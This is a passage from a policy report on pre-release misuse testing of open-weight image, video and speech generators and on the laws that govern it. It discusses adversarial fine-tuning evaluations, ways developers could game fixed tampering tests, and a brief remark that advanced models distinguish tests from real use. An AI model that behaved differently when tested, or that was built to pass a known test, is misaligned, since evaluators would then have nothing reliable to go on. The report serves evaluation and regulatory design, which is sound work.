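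OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its own closed model o3 and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. In biology, gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. It generally beat the other open models, but often only by a small margin. In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made no clear difference. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time, which extra hacking practice did not fix.

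According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the company's "High" danger level in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, and it published the weights.

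Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fine-tune the rival open models for harm or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, and therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. This probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so it doesn't undermine the decision to release it. The flaw would matter more under a law that capped how much risk a model could add. A developer that compared its own fine-tuned model with unmodified rivals might fail unfairly, while one that compared its unmodified model with fine-tuned rivals would pass too easily.

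The baseline also changed during the tests. SecureBio, which ran some of them, found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed R1-0528. Then Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out, and OpenAI found them competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The marginal risk of gpt-oss had fallen within weeks, although the model was no safer. Wallace and colleagues therefore advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, since a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

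### What outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to comment on its method. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, made 17 of them. OpenAI counts nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, while METR's table lists eight. METR considers one of its six urgent recommendations only partly addressed.

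In response to the review, OpenAI corrected a biology test that had overestimated performance, added training data closer to that test and described its imagined attacker more clearly.

But METR could examine only part of the decision. OpenAI limited METR to recommendations that the company could carry out in 14 business days, and did not ask whether the weights should be released. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this process did not change its conclusions, though at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to an earlier draft.

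OpenAI only partly addressed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see the scores and the verdict but can't check how the scores led to the verdict. A legal standard would have to fix that, for example by requiring developers to file their thresholds with a regulator before testing begins.

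### Choosing what to do to an image model

gpt-oss handles only text. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. Thinking Machines has since tested fine-tuned versions of Inkling, which accepts images and audio, but it looked for help with weapons and cyberattacks. No developer of an image, video or speech generator appears to have published a comparable test.

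OpenAI's method would need changes to suit image generators. OpenAI assumed an attacker with a budget of at least a million dollars, because biological weapons might attract people with that much money. Someone who wants fake nudes of a colleague needs only a gaming computer and a few photographs, so a realistic test of an image generator could cost far less.

The testers would still have to choose among many modifications. Besides fine-tuning, Casper and colleagues list merging models, deleting some of the weights, rounding the weights, and training a new model on the old one's outputs. For fine-tuning alone, testing every combination of three sets of pictures, four learning rates (how far each step moves the weights), three lengths of training and three methods would take 108 runs. At 16 minutes each, the time Creţu and colleagues needed to fine-tune their small image models, the runs would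 take 29 hours on one graphics card. Each run could take much longer with a large video generator, and Casper and colleagues write that nobody yet knows which attacks testers can safely skip.

A test could sensibly start with what people already do, such as training adapters on photographs of a person and fine-tuning models on adult pictures. Testing for those two would miss unusual attacks but include the common ones.

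### How precise a pass mark can be

Suppose a rule lets a model produce prohibited images on at most 5% of attempts. Testers generate 1,000 pictures and find 40 bad ones, a rate of 4%. The 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 0.012

or 1.2 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.8% to 5.2%, so the test can't quite show that the model passes. About 1,500 pictures would be enough in this case, but a model with a measured rate of 4.8% would need about 44,000.

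Even if none of the 1,000 pictures is bad, the model's true rate of bad pictures could be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, a misuser would need about 1,000 tries for a 95% chance of success, which a home computer could run in an evening. These calculations assume that the test prompts resemble the ones misusers will write, and that assumption is a larger source of error than chance.

Someone then has to judge the pictures. For gpt-oss, OpenAI could use another language model to mark many of the answers against a list written by experts. It is harder to write a list for judging whether a person in a picture is recognisable or looks under 18. Automated image classifiers are fast, but even a low error rate can distort the result when bad pictures are rare. If 50 of 10,000 pictures were bad, a classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 145 pictures, of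 which about 100 would be harmless. The measured rate of bad pictures would be almost three times the true rate.

People can look for the classifier's mistakes by checking everything it flags and a random sample of the rest. This takes much less work than checking every output, but the work is unpleasant, and two labellers may disagree about a face.

### Building a model to pass

Casper and colleagues warn that without common tampering evaluations, developers have an incentive to game the tests with superficial safeguards. If the law required only an input-output evaluation, the easiest way to pass would be a quick round of concept erasure, which a hobbyist could undo within hours.

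Developers can also game a fixed tampering evaluation. If they know that the official attack lasts 500 steps at a certain learning rate, they can train the model to resist exactly that. GIFT, which resisted tampering for about 600 steps, might pass such a test and fail one twice as long. Rosati and colleagues could change how quickly a model learned without changing its answers, which suggests another way to game the test. Testers could keep some prompts and one attack secret and replace them regularly.

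They would also need to confirm that the developer publishes the version they tested. Wallace and colleagues evaluated a near-final version of gpt-oss, so their results differ slightly from those for the released model. The difference was probably harmless, but a developer could submit a heavily filtered model and publish a different one. Comparing the files' cryptographic fingerprints, short codes that change if any weight changes, would reveal the switch with little effort.

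Tse and colleagues mention the further problem that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This matters for vision-language models, but an ordinary diffusion model has no comparable way to reason about who is asking.

### Testing for images that are illegal to make

CSAM is one of the most serious harms and the hardest to test for. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating or possessing CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM, is a crime in Britain. A tester who prompts a model to see whether it will produce such an image therefore commits the offence if it does. Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025) records a warning to the House of Lords that developers and safety organisations could face prosecution for this.

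In November 2025 the British government proposed legal protection for testing models before release. The proposal was an amendment to a bill still before Parliament, so DIGIT, a technology news site, was premature in reporting that the government had "approved" charities and technology firms to run such tests. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), the amendment replaced a narrower clause on child sexual abuse material and extended the protection to tests for non-consensual intimate images and extreme pornography.

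The bill became law in spring 2026 as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which lets a minister make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to the relevant offences. That power took effect on 29 June 2026, but testers aren't protected until the minister makes the regulations and authorises them, possibly subject to conditions and fees. It is not clear that either step has happened yet. The scheme also permits tests without requiring them, so a developer that doesn't want to know the results can decline to take part.

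The same Act will make it illegal to adapt, possess or supply an image generator optimised to produce CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence had not come into force by August 2026. Once it does, a tester who fine-tunes a model in a tampering evaluation, to measure the worst it can do, might end up with an illegal file. According to the factsheet, the testing defence can cover possession of such generators, so an authorised tester could carry out both kinds of evaluation.

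American developers seem to have no equivalent of the British defence. Federal law covers computer-generated images that viewers can't distinguish from photographs of a real child, and Meta believes it forbids even safety tests. Cinder still checked the FLUX.2 models for possible CSAM. But a legislator could hardly require every developer to do something that may be a crime. An American testing law would need a similar defence or would have to exclude these images.

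Without a defence, developers can check separately whether a model draws children in ordinary scenes and whether it draws naked adults. Both kinds of image are lawful in many countries. A model that draws both may be able to combine them. This is a reasonable warning sign but a poor standard for release, because many general-purpose image generators would fail it. The child with glasses that Creţu and colleagues used as a stand-in can't settle the matter either.

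### When a test is worth requiring

Testing takes the developer time and money, so a government needs criteria for deciding when it may demand a test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) draws them from European Union law, which requires a public measure to be suitable, necessary and balanced. The article came out of workshops held by the European Commission's AI Office, where several of its authors work, though they wrote in a personal capacity. It focuses on the most advanced general-purpose models, but the reasoning also applies to image generators.

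A suitable test gives enough information about the risk. To judge this, Mougan and colleagues ask whether the test is realistic, sensitive to differences between models, specific to the harm and scientifically rigorous. Testing an open-weight image generator with its safety filter on is unrealistic, since people who want to misuse it will switch the filter off. A tampering evaluation can be insensitive to differences between models. For example, if every model produces NCII on 70% of attempts after a day of fine-tuning, reporting how many steps, minutes or euros each model took to get there would be more informative than the final figure.

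A test is necessary if no test that burdens developers less is at least as informative. The burden includes intrusion into the developer's business as well as cost. The option of testing open models after release, as Cinder did with FLUX.2's rivals, doesn't make tests before release unnecessary. A regulator could do this without burdening developers at all, but people would already have copies of the models.

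Balance means a test's burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. Mougan and colleagues would judge that burden in light of the developer's size and how it distributes the model. They would also consider whether the developer caused its own difficulties, as a company presumably would by leaving testing until the week before launch. When little is known about a model's risks, they suggest choosing the test based on early signs such as open availability and the likely number of users.

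One recommendation is to start with cheap tests and move to expensive ones only if the results are worrying or unclear. In cybersecurity, for example, testers can start with a simple test in which they show the model which lines of a program contain the flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to find flaws in realistic conditions, so the testers can stop.

An image generator that produces no prohibited pictures in a cheap input-output evaluation may still have an ability that its developer suppressed, so testers can't stop after that evaluation. They could stop early if the unmodified model readily produces sexual images of real people, because an expensive tampering evaluation would then add little. The cheapest test that could rule out much of the risk is probably to train an ordinary adapter on a few photographs of a person. If the resulting images still don't resemble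 that person, the model is unlikely to be much use for making non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

Mougan and colleagues accept that no formula can weigh the information a test provides against the burden it imposes, and that someone must judge. For a widely released image or video generator, a few days of testing seems easy to justify if the results could change what the developer, a platform or a customer does. It is harder to justify for a minor update or a student's experimental model that generates only landscapes.

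### A draft test set

The tests below are the smallest set that the evidence seems to support for an image or video generator. Every test runs with the safety filter off. The developer publishes the results and the fingerprint of the tested file, and the set has no pass mark.

| Test | Method | Result to publish | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 200 prompts for sexual images of adults, some disguised and some with a photograph to edit, each tried with 20 random noise patterns | Share of attempts and share of prompts that succeed | Abilities that fine-tuning would restore |
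| Likeness | An adapter for each of 10 adult volunteers, trained on five photographs; 20 prompts with 20 noise patterns each | How often the picture is both sexual and recognisable | Better adapter methods that appear later |
| Removal of safeguards | Fine-tuning on lawful adult pictures with one public and one secret method; 50 prompts with 20 noise patterns each after 100, 500 and 2,000 steps | Success rate at each point, with time and cost | Merging and other attacks; more skilled attackers |
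| Ingredients of CSAM | 50 prompts for children in ordinary scenes, with 20 noise patterns each, read alongside the results for adult nudity | Whether the model can draw both | Whether it combines them, and how realistically |
| Baseline | The same tests on a leading open model and on one from a fixed earlier date | The difference from each | Closed services and private models that people might use instead |

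All photographs of real people in these tests would show adult volunteers who had consented. Using 20 noise patterns per prompt helps catch rare failures. The two baselines show what the new model adds and how much has accumulated since the earlier date. Unlike OpenAI, the testers would fine-tune the comparison models as well as the new one. A public body could fine-tune and test the comparison models once and share the results, so that each developer had to test only its own model.

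There seem to be no published figures for what such tests cost a small laboratory, so the figures here are rough estimates. The first four tests need 15,000 pictures, which FLUX 3 Image Klein would take about 38 hours to generate on a mid-range graphics card. If two people each spent ten seconds on every picture, they would need 83 hours in total, or about €2,500 at an assumed €30 an hour. Training the adapters would add some computing time. Generating ten-second clips with LTX-2.5 would take about four days on half of a large server.

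These figures leave out the cost of writing the prompts, finding the volunteers, building the software and getting legal advice. Unless a public body supplied these, they could easily cost a university group working alone more than the tests themselves. Independent testing would cost more, but a regulator could reserve it for models likely to attract many users and check a random sample of the others.

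Even if every developer ran these tests honestly, the results would not predict how much abuse follows a release, because this also depends on how many people adopt the model and what they build on it. A video model that generates speech would need a separate test for voice cloning. Until testers have a legal defence, anyone outside government who directly checked whether a model produces CSAM would risk prosecution.

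## What laws and government testing schemes cover today

As of early December 2026, no law clearly requires developers to test an open-weight image, video or speech model for potential misuse before releasing it. Chinese rules and a new EU ban come closest. The other regimes either cover a different kind of model or apply only after someone has done harm.

| Regime | What brings a model under it | Misuse test before the weights are public? |
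|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Broad abilities and, as a rough guide, over 10²³ training operations | No |
| EU duties on models with systemic risk | Over 10²⁵ training operations, or a Commission decision | Yes, but few image or speech models are likely to qualify |
| EU ban on "nudification" systems | Ability to make sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people, or CSAM | Not expressly, and the ban may not reach bare weights |
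| US federal framework | Advanced hacking ability | No, it is voluntary |
| Arkansas Act 827 | Use of an image generator to make a deepfake | No, the state can sue afterwards |
| Chinese rules | Public services in China, and tools that generate or edit faces or voices | An assessment for services, unclear for weights alone |
| British criminal law | Generators made for sexual abuse | No |

### General-purpose models under the EU's AI Act

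The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes AI systems, such as apps and chatbots, from the general-purpose models inside them. It applies to providers of both, including those based outside the EU, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Whether an image generator fits that definition is debatable. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video. Large image and video generators therefore count. A model trained only to transcribe speech does not, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations.

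Developers of general-purpose models have four main duties. They must document the model, including how they tested it and what they found, and give technical information to companies that build on it. They must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires developers to test for misuse, but a developer that runs tests must record the results and show them to the authorities on request.

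The Act exempts open-weight developers from documenting the model and informing other companies if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This removes the only general duty that mentions test results. Under the guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify. If the FLUX.2 models count as general-purpose, the two smallest, which Black Forest Labs released under Apache 2.0, could be exempt, but FLUX.2 dev could not, because its licence is non-commercial.

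### How far image generators are from the systemic-risk threshold

The exemption disappears for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Their developers must evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the risks they find. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. For most current designs, developers can estimate that number with

*C* ≈ 6 · *N* · *D*

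where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of pieces of data the network processes during training, counting repeats. The 6 comes from one multiplication and one addition per weight when the network makes its estimate, and about twice as many again when the program works out how to adjust the weights.

If a model with 5.6 billion weights, the size of FLUX 3 Image Klein, processes each picture as 4,096 patches, its training would pass 10²³ operations after about 730 million pictures, which is plausible for a serious image generator. It would need about 73 billion pictures to reach 10²⁵.

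Early versions of Stable Diffusion may have used less computation in training than the Commission's rough minimum for a general-purpose model. The model card for version 1.4 lists 150,000 hours of training on Nvidia A100 processors. If the processors ran at 30% of their maximum speed, training took about 5 × 10²² operations, which is half that minimum and 1/200 of the systemic-risk threshold.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It may consider how many people use the model and what media it handles, so an image generator with tens of millions of downloads might conceivably qualify on impact. The Commission doesn't seem to have tried this.

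Even if an image generator is designated, its developer might not run the tests that matter most for such models. Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which requires signatories to assess four risks in every case: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over the model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, but sexual images are not among the four.

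These duties mostly don't apply to people who modify models. Under the guidelines, someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model counts as the provider of a new one only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Training an adapter takes a tiny fraction of that.

### The ban on nudification systems

The EU's newest rule is an AI Act ban, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate material or CSAM (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). According to Köver's *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (2026), members of the European Parliament had pushed for the ban, and the surge of images from Grok publicized the problem most widely.

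The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. A parallel clause covers CSAM. The official wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), sets different conditions for users and suppliers. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. Suppliers break it if making the material is the system's intended purpose, or if all of these conditions hold:

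- The system's design, training or abilities make the material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".
- Getting that outcome does not require "significant technical modification".
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the outcome and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

The second route matters for general image generators, which aren't designed for abuse. Many would probably meet the condition about foreseeable outcomes. A European watchdog tested nine leading image tools on Hugging Face, and seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). Of all the tools the watchdog looked at, only 3% had any moderation.

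The ban indirectly requires developers to test their safeguards, though it does not explicitly require them to run a test, report a number or wait for approval. The recitals (introductory paragraphs that explain a law and guide its interpretation) in the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of prohibited material. A developer with no test results would struggle to demonstrate either. Nobody has yet expressed the threshold that safeguards must meet as a number.

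The recitals also allow red-teaming and evaluation to check whether a system complies with the CSAM ban, where national law gives testers a defence. Testers may therefore be protected in some member states but not in others, where they would face the difficulty that Britain is trying to solve by authorising testers.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized companies, so a studio with a turnover of €1 million would risk at most €70,000. That might still exceed the cost of basic tests, but a careless developer could reasonably doubt that anyone would check. Köver writes that national authorities enforce the ban and that the German authority, the Bundesnetzagentur, has received just over 40 new positions for its AI work. The Commission's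 AI Office is solely responsible for some systems, mainly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

### Whether the ban reaches published weights

Someone who packages an open model in an undressing app clearly supplies a prohibited system, but it is less clear how the ban applies to the developer who published the model's weights.

The ban's wording favours the developer because it prohibits "AI systems" and never mentions models. According to the AI Act's recitals, a model is a component that needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system. The legislators could have included models in the ban, since another provision in the same July amendments lets providers of "AI systems and models" process sensitive data to correct bias.

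But other passages suggest that the ban can apply to open releases. The recitals list data cleaning and refusal training among the possible safeguards, and a model's developer takes both steps, usually before any app exists. The recitals also mention "open-source releases" when explaining that corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a provider distributes a system. That mention would be odd if the ban never applied to such releases.

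Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software does not apply to prohibited systems, but doubts that the ban covers distributing weights alone in the same way as supplying a finished system.

The ban is probably best read as covering a ready-to-run package but not a bare weights file. Many developers publish the weights with code that generates pictures, and some add a demonstration page. A court could treat either as a system. If so, a developer could reduce its legal risk by publishing less software, without making the weights any safer. Volunteers would supply the missing code within days, as they did for VibeVoice.

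If a release does count as a system, much depends on the meaning of "significant technical modification". Switching off a safety filter often means changing a line or two of code, which does not seem significant. If it isn't, a filter alone would be a weak defence for a downloadable generator. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it can take only minutes, and loading an adapter someone else trained takes seconds.

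If regulators call fine-tuning significant, a developer's model would mainly need to do well on an input-output evaluation with the filter off. If they don't, the model would need to do well on a tampering evaluation, and it is doubtful that any capable open image generator could do so with today's safeguards. The same sentence could therefore set a moderate safety standard or come close to banning open image generators.

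According to Köver, the civil-society group AlgorithmWatch warns that making open developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse research and leave the market to a few large companies. Köver thinks the new rules take account of this, because anyone who deliberately modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, is responsible for the result as a new system. This protects the original developer only if the change was substantial. If the change was so easy that a child could make it, both the original developer and the person who modified the model might be liable.

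The Commission may soon clarify some of this. On 2 December it began consulting on draft guidelines for the ban, and the consultation runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The EU ban on AI nudification apps covers audio only when it is sexual, so it doesn't apply to a model that imitates someone's grandson asking for money. The EU rule most relevant to that model is a labelling requirement. The provider must build in a mark that software can detect, but doesn't have to test how well the model impersonates people. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that the transition period for labelling AI-generated content ended the day the ban took effect.

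### The White House framework

The American government's scheme for testing models before release covers cybersecurity risks. President Trump set up the voluntary framework by executive order on 2 June 2026. Developers of the most advanced models can give the government early access so that it can evaluate those risks, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).

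The news that followed was confusing for open-weight developers. On 3 August an official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Two days later Dahlkamp and colleagues, citing anonymous sources, reported that it would not apply to open-weight models. On 13 August PYMNTS relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models after all, once they matched the most advanced models in ability.

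As of 9 September, the framework was still secret, and more than 25 organisations from the political left and right had asked the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had shown it to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The White House does not appear to have published it since, so in December open-weight developers still have to rely on press reports to learn whether it applies to their models.

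The answer hardly matters for image, video and speech generators, because all the reports describe a review of hacking ability. MacCarthy's proposal to make the review permanent and mandatory would affect these models only if the review covered a wider range of risks.

Other American laws leave the same gap. The 2025 federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) punishes people who publish the images and makes platforms remove them, but it does not require model developers to test their models. California's SB 53, as signed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to disclose information about catastrophic risks. That threshold is about 2,000 times the estimated compute used to train Stable Diffusion 1.4.

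### Suing developers in Arkansas

Arkansas Act 827, the 2025 law that lets the state's attorney general sue developers of image generators, has no computing threshold. Whether it applies depends on what a generator did, so the developer of a small model that runs on a gaming computer can be sued just as the developer of a large one can.

The Act's standard is vague. A developer must have had "reasonable safeguards", and a court would have to decide whether that means a removable filter, filtered training data or a full red-teaming exercise like the one for FLUX.2. There seem to be no publicly known lawsuits against developers under the Act, so courts have no ruling to follow.

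An attorney general would also have to connect a deepfake with a particular model. A company that runs a closed generator may have a record of the request, but a picture made on someone's own computer, perhaps with two adapters and a merged model, may carry no trace of where it came from. Police might find the software on a suspect's machine, but many cases would never reach the point of a search. The developers of the most widely modified models could therefore be among the hardest to sue successfully.

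The Act may still encourage testing, as liability generally does, but developers can't learn from it which tests to run. A state agency could help by publishing a set of tests and, when a developer runs them, counting that towards reasonable safeguards.

### Chinese rules on faces, voices and public services

China regulated AI models by what they do before the EU did. Its provisions on "deep synthesis", the official term for generating or altering media with AI, took effect in January 2023. Companies that provide models, templates or other tools that can generate or edit faces or voices must carry out a security assessment, either themselves or through a specialist body. The requirement applies regardless of model size, so on its face it would cover a voice cloner with 1.7 billion weights as well as an image generator.

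However, the provisions cover internet services within mainland China. They also cover companies that give those services technical support, which might include a developer whose weights a Chinese app uses. It is much less certain that they apply to a developer that only uploads weights to a foreign website.

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. They exclude organisations that develop the technology without offering it to that public. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

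TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, shows what an assessment can involve. Testers ask the service at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

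This is a real threshold, which most Western proposals lack, but it would need heavy adaptation to serve as a minimum for open weights. The list of unacceptable content begins with political offences, such as inciting people to subvert state power, and covers many other subjects, including pornography. A service could give a bad answer one time in ten and still pass, which would hardly slow down someone generating pictures at home.

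The assessment also examines the service as customers use it, with its filters running. A Chinese company could pass with its own app and then publish the same model's weights without the filters, and the pass would be little evidence of what people could do with the downloaded model. This may help explain why Brooks complains that certain Chinese teams publish weights with few safeguards against NCII, even though China has some of the strictest rules on generated media.

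### British offences for makers and suppliers

Britain relies on criminal law. In October 2026 the Home Office published *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators*, guidance for police on new offences that cover nudification tools. It is also an offence, under the Crime and Policing Act, to make or supply a generator optimised for CSAM.

These offences can deter someone who builds an undressing app or sells an adapter designed for abuse. They probably have little effect on the developer of a general image generator, who does not optimise it for such uses. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, and it concentrates on the most advanced systems. The scheme for authorised testers is also voluntary.

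### Why computing power and hacking ability miss small generators

Thresholds based on computing power have advantages. A developer can estimate how much computing power a model will use before training begins, and a regulator can check the estimate against records of hardware and electricity. Small developers know they are exempt. For language models, computing power is also somewhat related to the risks that worry governments, since more training has generally produced models that are better at many tasks, including dangerous ones.

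The relation between computing power and harm is much weaker for sexual images. A fairly small network can learn to draw a convincing body and put a new face on it. The early versions of Stable Diffusion, which people widely adapted for adult content, probably fell below every computing threshold discussed here and couldn't write malicious code. The best-documented harms from open models therefore come from models that the main testing regimes don't cover.

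Lowering the threshold would not fix this. A limit of 10²² operations would cover Stable Diffusion, but also many language and scientific models that can't generate images. It would become less accurate each year, because developers keep finding ways to get the same quality from less training. A developer could also train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model's total might then include only some of the relevant computing power.

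Adding more abilities to the White House's list would not help if the review still covered only the most advanced general-purpose models. A generator could be the best in the world at imitating faces but mediocre at everything else, so it would not be reviewed.

### A trigger based on what a model does

The alternative is to require testing based on what a model does. The EU ban and the Chinese provisions show that legislators can write such a rule, though neither contains a definition that a testing requirement could use unchanged.

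One possible definition would apply the duty to any open-weight model that generates images, video or speech. Anyone can apply the definition by reading the model's description. It would cover Stable Diffusion, Wan 2.x and VibeVoice, but also a program that sharpens old photographs, a generator of X-ray images for training doctors and a student's model that paints landscapes.

A narrower definition, covering only models that can produce a realistic likeness of an identifiable person, would match the harm much more closely. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the rule requires testing. A quick screening test, using an adapter or a voice clone of a consenting volunteer, could settle most cases. If nobody recognised the volunteer in the result, the developer could stop there, probably within an afternoon for a model that generates landscapes.

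Legislators could instead base rules on a model's purpose, as the British offences do. That would burden ordinary developers least and cover undressing apps, but it would miss nearly all the general-purpose models those apps use.

Functions can also change after release, as when researchers added voice cloning to a video-and-sound model. A definition limited to the published file would miss such a model, while one that included everything a skilled person could add might cover almost any generator. The phrase "significant technical modification" is an attempt to limit which changes count. For a testing duty, a list of specific modifications would be clearer than the word "significant". The rule could count an ability if an ordinary adapter or a set amount of fine-tuning brings it out, and a regulator could update the list as tools improve.

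A model that nobody downloads does little harm, so a legislator could also exempt models with fewer than 10,000 downloads a month, the cut-off Kamachee and colleagues used to select video models. But downloads are known only after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights. The exemption could instead be based on downloads of the developer's earlier models. That would exempt most students and hobbyists, but it would also have exempted Stability AI when it released Stable Diffusion in August 2022.

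A model's function is a poor trigger for regulating vision-language models, because almost all of them can describe a photograph, and that ability is useful to a blind person, a virologist and a stalker. General capability is a better guide to whether a model could help with biological weapons, and a computing threshold is a reasonable first approximation of that capability. A law could therefore cover generators based on their output and general-purpose models based on their capability, and apply both criteria to models that are both.

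The definition of which models must be tested needs to be more precise if a model that fails must stay private. Covering a model by mistake could then keep a useful model from the public, and developers would have good reason to dispute the wording. A broad definition works much better if developers only have to run a few days of tests and publish the results, because including some harmless models by mistake wastes only a little time and money.

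## Whether a standard could reach foreign developers and model-sharing sites

A law can define exactly which models need testing and still have little power over the companies that make them. Many leading open video models come from China, so opponents can object that a European or American testing law would bind only developers who already test, while anyone who wanted an unsafe model would download a foreign one.

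### Where the most used open models come from

Five of the ten popular video model families that Kamachee and colleagues identified in October 2025 come from Chinese companies: Alibaba's Wan 2.x, Tencent's HunyuanVideo, Z.AI's CogVideoX, and ByteDance's SeedVR2 and AnimateDiff-Lightning. Stability AI in London made two, and Nvidia and Genmo in the United States and Lightricks in Israel made one each. The shares that Kamachee and colleagues measured for the Chinese families add up to about 83% of the adult model results on Civitai and its archive, and 49% of the adult results on Reddit.

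Nobody seems to have published a similar ranking for late 2026, or for image or speech models at any date. In video, the rapid spread of MiniMax H3 suggests Chinese developers are still ahead. Image generators come from a wider mix of countries, with Flux from Germany, Stable Diffusion from Britain, and newer models from Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent. In speech, Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS competes with American models such as VibeVoice and Chatterbox.

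Figures for all model types combined are easier to find. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the leading repository over the past year, according to a congressional investigation summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face in *Two Loops*. Many of the models counted are language models, so the totals are a poor guide to who makes image or speech generators.

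As the objection says, a law that bound every developer outside China would have missed most of the adult video models on Civitai. But it would also have bound developers who don't already test. Of the five non-Chinese video model families, only Nvidia's Cosmos came with documents that reported tests for sexual content, so the law would have changed what Stability AI, Lightricks and Genmo had to publish.

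A standard could also reach some Chinese companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance do business in Europe, so a regulator there could fine them. A small team that only uploads files would have much less to lose.

### What two House committees recommend

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and Select Committee on China published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. In the foreword, they compare these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Congress spent about $5 billion to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment, and the chairs think models will be harder to remove because someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from.

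Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs make 12 recommendations. They want the government to support American open-weight models, set a standard for recording where a model came from, and evaluate Chinese models systematically. They would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the ban would also cover federal systems and allow narrow waivers.

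The chairs are worried about cyberattacks, dependence on China and the copying of American models, and none of their five main findings is about sexual images or cloned voices. Their recommendations could affect a company that uses Qwen for customer service, but not someone who makes fake nudes at home and doesn't depend on federal contracts. The recommendation for systematic evaluation would be the most useful one for image and video models if the government tested for this kind of misuse.

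Existing American restrictions have the same limit. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Sharma writes in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), a September article in the legal publication Lawfare, that every restriction Congress has enacted works through the government's own purchasing. Sharma adds that a ban on downloads may not be lawful.

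### What export rules can control

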